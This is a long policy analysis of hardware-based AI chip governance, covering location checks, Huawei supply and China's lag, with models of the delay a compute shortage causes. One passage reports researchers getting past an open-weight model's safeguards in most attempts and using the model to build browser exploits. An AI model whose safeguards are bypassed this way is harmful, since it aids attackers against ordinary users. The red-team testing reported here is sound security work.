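The forecast was wrong about Huawei mainly because it treated HBM as a hard limit, and Huawei got around the limit by giving half its chips ordinary memory. But the 950PR is a poor substitute for an H200, because Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, and its memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Forecasts of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's have been more accurate, because both companies made more chips than expected. CFR predicted that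 Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027, and Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 was almost exactly the same.

### What one favoured laboratory could get

National totals matter less if the Chinese state gives one laboratory first call on the chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support the whole development of a model like K3. Experiments and smaller trial models take up most of a project's compute, perhaps four-fifths or more, so this is more than the final training run alone would need. That many chips would be 3 to 7 per cent of Huawei's 2026 chip output. If the laboratory needed the better 950DTs, it would take 16 to 31 per cent of those, a heavy demand but one a government could impose.

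There is little sign that Beijing has done this so far. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, around 1 per cent of the year's production. A state that wanted a national champion could give one company a third of the year's production, about thirty times as many chips.

Even with a third of Huawei's 2026 output, a Chinese laboratory would have less computing power than the largest American laboratories. That share is equivalent to about 290,000 H100s on paper, and less in practice for training. OpenAI was already using about six times as much at the end of 2025. The Chinese laboratory could build models of K3's class on uncovered chips alone, but it would run far fewer experiments than its American rivals and wait longer for each result.

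## Whether mandatory mechanisms drive buyers to other chips

Users who expect a mechanism to stop or expose them have good reason to avoid chips that carry one. Critics of the Chip Security Act fear that a mandate would also make ordinary foreign buyers trust American chips less, and that some would switch to chips without mechanisms, reducing the rule's coverage. The makers of those chips would then gain revenue and experience and close the performance gap with Nvidia, so later buyers would give up less performance by switching.

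Even if all of this happens, the effect could be small. Its size depends on how many buyers leave because of the mechanism rather than for other reasons, and on whether another maker has chips to sell them.

### The critics' case and the supporters' reply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, came out against the Act in March 2026. SIA (2026) warned that rushing unproven security features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies" and could hold back exports of American AI systems. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology argued instead that the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive, in a letter to congressional leaders described in ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. Both sides have money at stake, since SIA's members sell chips and the six companies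 might win business from a tracking rule.

In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS expects governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for suppliers that Washington cannot supervise. Chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain customers by seeming politically neutral, even if their chips were no better.

Supporters reply that verification would let the United States export more chips. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, regulators who cannot track chips must either block sales to regions with a smuggling problem, which pushes honest buyers there towards Chinese suppliers, or allow the sales and accept the smuggling. If they could check that chips stayed where they were meant to be, they could approve sales they would otherwise refuse.

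Suppose Malaysian companies want 100,000 chips, and the Commerce Department would approve 60 per cent of their orders without location checks and 80 per cent with them. Exports would rise as long as less than a quarter of the demand went elsewhere, because 80 per cent of 75,000 is 60,000. But if the approval rate did not rise, any demand that went elsewhere would reduce exports. So the supporters' reply also depends on a prediction about how Commerce would behave. CSIS notes that the original bill let the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to export rules based on how well exporters complied, but that power would not commit the Secretary to loosening the rules.

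The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mechanisms would need extra components, draw more power and slow the chips down, and that countries might therefore turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. That may be true of some hardware mechanisms, but location checks by signal timing should cost very little. CSIS, which is critical of the bill, puts the firmware update at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figures come to about $2 per chip across the 6 million or so AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. If only exported chips bore the cost, it would be about $10 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

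The Center's security concern is harder to dismiss. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in hospitals or military systems, or shut them down if the mechanism included a kill switch. The Act does not require kill switches, but it requires a later assessment of stronger mechanisms, so a company planning to run a data centre for five years has to consider what Commerce might require in year three. Supporters of building the hardware now and choosing the conditions later see that flexibility as an advantage, but it is a risk to a foreign buyer.

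Honest buyers could also face false alarms. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond may be in a warehouse. Some data centres have no internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund replies that such sites could use audits instead, which might also satisfy buyers who dislike signals leaving their servers, if Commerce let them choose.

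CSIS and the Center both compare the Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Clipper failed commercially, and the Center counts only one commercial phone that included it. The CAIS Action Fund answers that a location check reads no data, needs no new hardware and stays under the company's control. A more important difference for substitution is that people who disliked Clipper could easily use other encryption, while buyers who dislike tracked Nvidia chips have to accept much weaker chips.

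Clipper may be a better warning about evasion than about lost customers. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center misdescribes this as unauthorised access through the backdoor.

### What China did without a mandate

The best evidence that fear of tracking affects purchases comes from China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. Washington lifted the block in July, and a few weeks later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations and be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the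 chips had backdoors. In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the bill fuelled the Chinese authorities' concerns, and the timing fits. But no law required the H20 to carry a mechanism, and the bill did not require remote shutdown. The dispute shows at most that talk of tracking gave Beijing a reason, or a pretext, to discourage purchases.

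Dropping the bill might not have removed that reason. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location tracking. A buyer who believes Nvidia would track its customers for Washington therefore has reason to be suspicious with or without a mandate.

Beijing then restricted a better chip, the H200, apparently for a different reason. By May 2026 Washington had reportedly cleared its sale to ten Chinese companies. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay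 in Hong Kong, which lacks the power supply to run them.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the stock equaled about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Reuters says Beijing is reluctant to approve the imports because it is concerned about depending on American technology, and does not mention tracking.

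The way Beijing rationed the chips also suggests that its motive was industrial policy. Officials reportedly allowed companies to use H200s for training models, the task for which Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running models. If officials had mainly feared that Washington could monitor or disable the H200s, they would hardly have reserved them for building China's most valuable models.

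Chinese companies still want American chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about 750,000 yuan (more than $100,000) per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reports that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. This was presumably to get around Beijing's block, since Washington had approved sales of this model.

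ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export limits. Their combined list price is above $35 billion, nearly three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expected for 2026. The Act probably would not cover these cards, because they seem to fall below the thresholds for controlled chips. So Chinese buyers who cannot get the best American chips may still buy from Nvidia by switching to chips the Act does not cover.

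### How much of the switching a mandate would cause

China was replacing foreign chips before Congress considered tracking them. CSIS notes that Beijing had used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads. To measure a mandate's effect, one has to compare Chinese purchases under it with what they would have been without it.

Suppose Nvidia offers China 600,000 H200s, and Beijing would let in 200,000 without a mandate but only 100,000 with one. Under the mandate, Chinese companies would go without 500,000 of the chips, but the mandate would be responsible for only 100,000 of those, because Beijing would have refused the other 400,000 anyway. Even if Beijing responded to a mandate by refusing every H200, China would lose at most the 200,000 it would otherwise have accepted, which is less than a quarter of Huawei's expected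 output for the year.

Huawei could not fill that gap quickly either, because the memory shortage limits how many chips it can make. A customer who switched from Nvidia would mostly take chips from another Chinese customer or bid up their price. Over several years, higher prices and more reliable demand could pay for more factories. But Beijing already provides that demand by keeping Nvidia out, and money alone won't buy Huawei the lithography machines it needs most.

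This reasoning applies to location checks, and an operating licence could have a larger effect. If Beijing mainly fears dependence, it has reason to refuse a chip that stops working without Washington's permission. It might accept none of the 200,000 chips it was prepared to take, and private companies that now pay three times last year's price might lose interest too. Nobody has tried selling licensed chips to China, so there is no evidence either way.

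### Buyers in the Gulf, South-East Asia and Europe

Outside China, the critics offer only predictions. Neither CSIS nor the Center names a buyer that has changed suppliers because of chip tracking. At most, CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, reporting that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from buying it or reconsidered, partly because of American control through its software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also contributed, so the software's own effect is unclear. A government that rejects the F-35 can also buy a good European fighter, but a European company looking for large quantities of a politically neutral AI chip would struggle to find one, since none of the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks is European or Israeli.

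For most buyers, the realistic alternative is Huawei, which has few chips to spare. According to Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China receive roughly 12 to 18 per cent of the world's new AI compute. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. If a tenth of that demand moved to Huawei, the company would have to export between a third and a half of this year's output. The rule would then cover only one or two percentage points less of the world's new compute.

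Those exports would also leave less compute for Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China. As long as that shortage lasts, the critics' worry that foreign buyers will switch is partly at odds with the worry that China's own AI programmes will gain compute.

Foreign customers could still help Huawei even if they buy few chips. Engineers who use its chips find faults in the software and write programs for it, and Nvidia's software is one of the reasons buyers prefer its hardware. A few thousand Ascends in Malaysian universities might therefore help Huawei more than their computing power suggests. The shortage may also end. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for China, Huawei could have plenty to export by 2030, so tracking could send buyers to Chinese chips by the end of the decade even if it doesn't in 2026.

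Gulf buyers have already accepted conditions to get American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The conditions did not require a mechanism on the chip, and buyers may find hardware tracking more intrusive than writing their own reports. Still, neither company responded to American oversight by making Huawei its main supplier.

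The only direct reaction concerning South-East Asia comes from a seller, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia hardware to customers in Malaysia, where exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips since November 2026. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that he could not yet tell whether it would slow business. He said that if promising to use Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, would help get sales approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

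That is what supporters of verification predict, but Rudometkin is one reseller, and he was speaking on the day Nvidia announced its tracking requirement. If he can sell only with a licence, he has reason to welcome tracking that helps him get one, but tracking would be less attractive to a buyer who could otherwise get chips without any checks.

Nvidia probably has more to lose than anyone if tracking drives customers away, yet it is now making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia had earlier opposed tighter controls. Three days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology. He presented the tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling and did not warn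 that it would drive customers away. However, he was under heavy pressure over chips reaching China and may have judged losing some customers preferable to facing stricter laws.

Critics could answer that a company's own tool is different from a legal mandate. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspect growing American control. Stanciuc reports that records from Fleet Intelligence feed into the Commerce Department's audits, so the difference is already small in practice.

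Once Nvidia enforces its requirement, its orders from foreign neoclouds will be the first large test of whether buyers leave over tracking. The results will be hard to interpret because Commerce's new licensing rule for Malaysia and four other countries arrived in the same month. If orders from those countries fall, either the tracking or the wait for a licence could be the cause. Orders from neoclouds in countries that need no new licence would show the effect of tracking more clearly.

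## Which actors matter and how much compute they need

A rule that leaves someone short of compute is worth having only if the shortage stops or delays what governments want to prevent. Four kinds of actor matter, and they need very different amounts of compute: a state with its own chip industry, a company in a country without one, a small group that downloads its models, and a party to an agreement that wants to prove it is complying.

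### The chips behind one large training run

Laws in California and New York single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format developers have long used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a realistic figure for a large cluster, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or perhaps half as many if the developer trained in 8-bit numbers.

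Going by rated performance, 32,000 H100s are equivalent to less than 4 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei's chips do worse in training than their ratings suggest, so the real share is larger. If we scale up Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3, the same run would need about 113,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 76,000 to 340,000 depending on efficiency and breakdowns. The central estimate is about 15 per cent of the chips with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is making this year. A company might struggle to get that many, but a government could assign them.

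A frontier model can be trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above that size. Both outsiders and Anthropic had expected much larger runs. In a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10²⁶-operation model, but that future models would be much bigger.

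On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and he guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. That would take 96,000 H100s for 90 days, which is still equivalent to only 11 per cent of Huawei's output on paper.

Supporters of chip rules reply that one training run is a small part of what a laboratory does. Part of this reply is now weaker, because people often add reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, to the figure for the main run. Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes that stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the post to which Nesov was replying. The figure does not seem to include failed runs, smaller trial models, generating synthetic training data, or serving users.

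Developers spend far more on experiments and other computing than on the final training run itself. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and similar costs between July and September 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of the quarter's spending. Laboratories with less money are in a similar position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

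If experiments take four-fifths of a project's compute, as Cunningham suggests, developing a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total. That would require 40,000 H100s for a year, or roughly 140,000 Ascends. China could run several such projects on Huawei's chips, but it could not run the dozens of parallel efforts that an American laboratory can, or serve as many users.

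### A state with its own chip industry

Even governing every American chip would not stop China from training one model with 10²⁶ operations, because Huawei can supply the hardware. A rule meant to prevent even a single dangerous model would therefore fail against China if that model takes 10²⁶ operations or fewer.

Governing only some chips could still reduce how much research China can do. By ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggled and rented chips provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. To remove that half, a government would need mechanisms on nearly all of those chips, and the mechanism for rented chips would have to be a licence tied to the customer.

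The current limit on renting chips is too loose to prevent moderately large training runs. A foreign data centre can apparently supply Chinese companies with about 760 H100-equivalents before it needs a licence. Those chips could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. 760 H100s could do that in five months.

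A shortage of compute may also become a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the research. A laboratory with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers to develop its next model. Epoch AI judged in April that the gains from using AI for research were perhaps noticeable but would probably become much larger within a few years.

### Why China is only months behind

Chinese laboratories do well with the compute they have, which is the hardest fact for supporters of chip governance to explain. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 93 days behind the best public closed models. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed one stays on its developer's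 servers.) The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind even though Amazon has one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world, so chips alone don't determine who is ahead.

Other measures give a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023,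 and never by less than four on its index.

So the lag is probably three to ten months, depending on the task. That is still short for a tenfold gap in compute, and the possible reasons have different implications for a chip rule.

American laboratories have better models than the public can use. On Anthropic's internal capability index, its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3, according to 机器之心. Anthropic took about two months to gain the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so at that pace a 6.9-point gain would take about three months. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but if those are no further ahead of their public models than the American ones are, Kimi's actual lag behind the frontier is at least three months and perhaps closer to six.

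Developers may also need less compute if they train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy but thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed to approach the frontier several times over. It also needs little data. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. No mechanism on a chip would stop distillation, but Anthropic and OpenAI can make it harder by restricting who uses their models. A laboratory that relies on distillation can follow the leader but will struggle to overtake it.

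Shared algorithms probably explain less, even though methods spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the American laboratories read Chinese papers too, and they can often get more out of the same idea. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods save little compute in a small run and a lot in a large one.

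Several leading Chinese laboratories have reportedly trained their latest models on imported and rented chips. The three-month lag therefore reflects how Chinese companies do with leakage, not how they would do on Huawei's chips alone. The best evidence for the latter is Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which scores well below the leading models, though Meituan is not China's strongest laboratory.

A short lag is also less surprising given how fast the frontier moves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as useful every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute is 11 months behind. If distillation reduces the effective gap to threefold, the lag falls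 to about five months, which is within the observed range. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that algorithms now account for a larger share of the growth and compute for a smaller one, but the lag depends only on the total.

On those assumptions, halving a Chinese laboratory's compute would add a little over three months to its lag. The lag figures are therefore strong evidence that a chip shortage does not prevent China from reaching a given capability, but they are consistent with a shortage delaying China.

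A three-month lag does not mean that China will catch up in three months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The catch-up time depends on future compute, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Forecasts have also overstated China's lag. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), although those benchmarks may not measure the abilities Amodei had in mind.

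### A company in a country without chipmakers

A company that the United States refuses to supply, such as one in Russia, is in a much weaker position than DeepSeek. Its government cannot order a domestic chipmaker to help, so every chip comes from abroad. The company can smuggle or rent American chips, buy old ones, or ask Huawei to supply it.

Huawei is the least promising of these. To replace 32,000 H100s in training, the company would need about 113,000 Ascends. These would cost about $2.3 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, against $800 million for the H100s, and Beijing would have to allow their export while Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Mechanisms on American chips could therefore constrain this company more than a Chinese one. A location check would expose the company's suppliers, and an operating licence that withstood tampering could leave it with chips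 that do not work.

Coverage matters as a share of the chips this buyer could buy or rent. Suppose the dealers and cloud providers willing to serve it can offer 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 70 per cent carry a secure licence, 30,000 remain, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 96 days instead of 90. At 95 per cent, the run takes 19 months. Most of the benefit therefore comes from covering the last few suppliers.

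Used chips are the weak point because a large training run needs so few of them. More than 8,000 AI chips reportedly reached Russia over six months. If each matched an H100 and one company had them all, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a year. A rule on new chips would take a long time to close off this supply. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with new security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older ones from frontier development. The older chips would still run after they were displaced.

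The company may also decide to download a Chinese model three months behind the frontier instead of training anything, if that model is good enough for its purpose.

### A small group with a downloaded model

Someone who uses a model Zhipu has already trained, such as GLM-5.3, needs no training compute of their own. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At $2 an hour per H100, $1,000 rents a server with eight H100s for less than three days.

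Zhipu's safeguards would not have stopped a criminal from doing the same. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

Adapting a model also takes little compute. One pass through 4 billion tokens, enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations on a model with 32 billion parameters. Eight H100s could do that in three days. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1.

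A location check would not flag a group that rents eight chips in an approved data centre. An operating licence would not stop the group either, unless the authority investigated every tiny customer. A rule to keep such groups from running dangerous models would need to cover almost every chip, down to gaming cards, which even Sastry and colleagues would leave uncovered. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

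A rule on large clusters might delay the developer that publishes the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave early access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. If a shortage of chips had delayed Zhipu by another two months, defenders would have had two more months to find and repair flaws. This indirect benefit ends when the model comes out, and it is uncertain because Zhipu has already trained an image model on Huawei's chips.

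### A party to an agreement

The incentives change if a government or laboratory has agreed to limit its training and wants others to believe it is complying. It then benefits from putting its chips under a mechanism, because chips without one would raise suspicion. Huawei's chips could be covered too if China signed such an agreement, because China could put the mechanism on its own hardware, which no American rule can achieve.

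Petrie and Aarne describe a possible design for such a mechanism. A second processor beside the AI chip watches what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules, and an enclosure protects both from tampering. A developer could then prove that it had trained no model above a certain size, while revealing nothing else about its models. The design would be public, so that each side could look for back doors. The enclosure only has to show signs of tampering if the goal is to verify past conduct. Guaranteeing future conduct is harder, because a party might openly leave the agreement and break the seals. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the chip when someone attacks it.

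A party could still behave perfectly on its covered chips and cheat on others. The uncovered compute sets a ceiling on how badly it can cheat. If every covered chip reports its work truthfully, a hidden run has to use uncovered chips, and its size cannot exceed their number times their speed times how long they run. At the end of 2025 China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents on its territory, by Epoch AI's median estimates. With the same assumptions as for the 10²⁶ example, the ceilings are:

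| Coverage | Uncovered H100-equivalents | Largest hidden run in 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 186,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 98.3% | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 99.6% | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 99.96% | 800 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

A cautious inspector would double these ceilings to allow for training in 8-bit numbers. Coverage of 90 per cent would be a great success for an export rule, but here it would allow a secret run six times the size of a frontier training run. The required coverage also rises as a country acquires chips. If its stock doubles, the uncovered share has to halve to keep the same ceiling.

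The ceiling is only as reliable as the count of chips. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone is 40 times the number of chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, so a treaty would have to start with an inventory.

Anthropic's disclosure makes this harder, because if 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, a useful limit must be at or below that figure. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators set their threshold for large developers at 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN calls the news really bad for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the algorithms helps anyone who has hidden one. Nesov replied that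 this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that even with the latest efficiency gains, a model as good as Fable 5 would need about 10²⁶ operations, which would put it out of reach of a few hundred hidden chips, at least until the algorithms improve again.

An agreement to slow research could tolerate larger gaps in oversight than a ban on training runs above a certain size. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish the share of compute used to make models more capable. In their hypothetical example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that robust audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat, which would be accurate enough to confirm a fall that large. But 6 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025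 is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

The technology for strict verification doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs, such as reliable on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a chip was used to train, are the least mature. He notes that CNAS allowed another four years after development for such hardware to spread widely enough. He would judge the mechanisms by whether they reveal tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can withstand every attack by a state.

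Inspectors would have to find the chips that never carry a meter by looking for the buildings that house them. Ansari considers electricity monitoring ready for finding large clusters, and infrared imaging can reveal the heat from undeclared ones. The 32,000 H100s in the example would draw about 22 megawatts before cooling, and Chinese chips would probably draw more for the same work. That power use is easy to spot in an empty valley but much harder to spot beside an aluminium smelter, where Harithas expects China to hide its clusters. Nobody has published how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training, so inspectors would need the right to inspect sites in person.

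## How the answer changes with the performance gap

How much a rule on American chips achieves depends largely on how much worse uncovered chips are. If uncovered chips were just as good, cheap and plentiful, users the rule refused would lose nothing by switching, and ordinary buyers might leave over a small inconvenience. If uncovered chips were very poor, refused users would suffer and ordinary buyers would tolerate much more inconvenience. A simple model helps with the cases in between, but its inputs are illustrative round numbers, so it is not a forecast.

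### Permitted and refused users

Let *g* be the full cost of a unit of compute on uncovered chips divided by its full cost on covered ones. Full cost includes chips, electricity, engineers' time and work lost to crashes. At *g* = 2, a training run that costs $100 million on covered chips costs $200 million on uncovered ones. Let *t* be the burden the mechanism places on its user, as a fraction of the full cost on covered chips.

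A permitted user pays 1 + *t* for a unit of covered compute and *g* for a unit of uncovered compute, and stays with covered compute as long as 1 + *t* is below *g*. The performance gap therefore limits the burden, *t*, that a rule can impose before ordinary buyers leave. The limit is 20 per cent of the cost of covered compute when *g* = 1.2 and 100 per cent when *g* = 2.

Location checks cost about $10 per exported chip on CSIS's upper figures, so *t* is 0.00025 for a $40,000 chip, far below the cap. With an operating licence, most of the burden comes from the buyer's fear of losing the chips. If a buyer sees a 10 per cent chance that the authority will stop the buyer's chips halfway through their life, it expects to lose 5 per cent of its compute, so *t* is about 0.05 and it stays even at *g* = 1.2. A buyer who puts the chance at 50 per cent expects to lose a quarter of its compute, which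 makes the rest a third more expensive. That buyer would stay at *g* = 2 but leave at *g* = 1.2.

A refused user switches to uncovered chips at any *g*, because covered chips are no use to it if the mechanism works. If its budget would have bought *B* units of covered compute, it gets the smaller of *B*/*g* and *S* units of uncovered compute, where *S* is the most it can obtain.

A programme might have enough money to buy 1 million H100-equivalents of covered chips, somewhat more than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If it bought uncovered chips instead and supply were unlimited, it would get 833,000 H100-equivalents at *g* = 1.2, 500,000 at *g* = 2 and 143,000 at *g* = 7. If it could obtain only 300,000, roughly a third of what Huawei will make in 2026, it would get 300,000 at *g* = 1.2 or 2, and still 143,000 at *g* = 7.

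### Turning lost compute into delay

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a programme that is short of chips can wait until better methods make up for the shortage. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a programme with a sixth of the compute it wanted is a year behind. At that rate, a programme whose compute has shrunk by a factor *L* is ln(*L*)/ln(6) years behind, so one that has lost half its compute is 0.39 years, or nearly five months, behind.

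The last column repeats the calculation with a slower, threefold yearly gain.

| *g* | Uncovered supply (*S*) | H100-equivalents obtained | Delay with sixfold gains | Delay with threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Unlimited | 833,000 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 | Unlimited | 500,000 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 7 | Unlimited | 143,000 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 8 months | 13 months |
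| 2 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 8 months | 13 months |
| 7 | 300,000 | 143,000 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 300,000, plus 100,000 diverted | 400,000 | 6 months | 10 months |

When supply is limited to 300,000, the delay is the same at *g* = 1.2 as at *g* = 2, because supply is the tighter limit whenever *g* is below *B*/*S* (3.3 here). Below that point, cheaper uncovered chips do not help the programme unless there are also more of them. Above it, the programme needs more money, which a government can often find. At *g* = 7, slightly more than doubling the budget would cut the delay from 13 months to 8. No budget could cut it further, because the programme would already have all 300,000.

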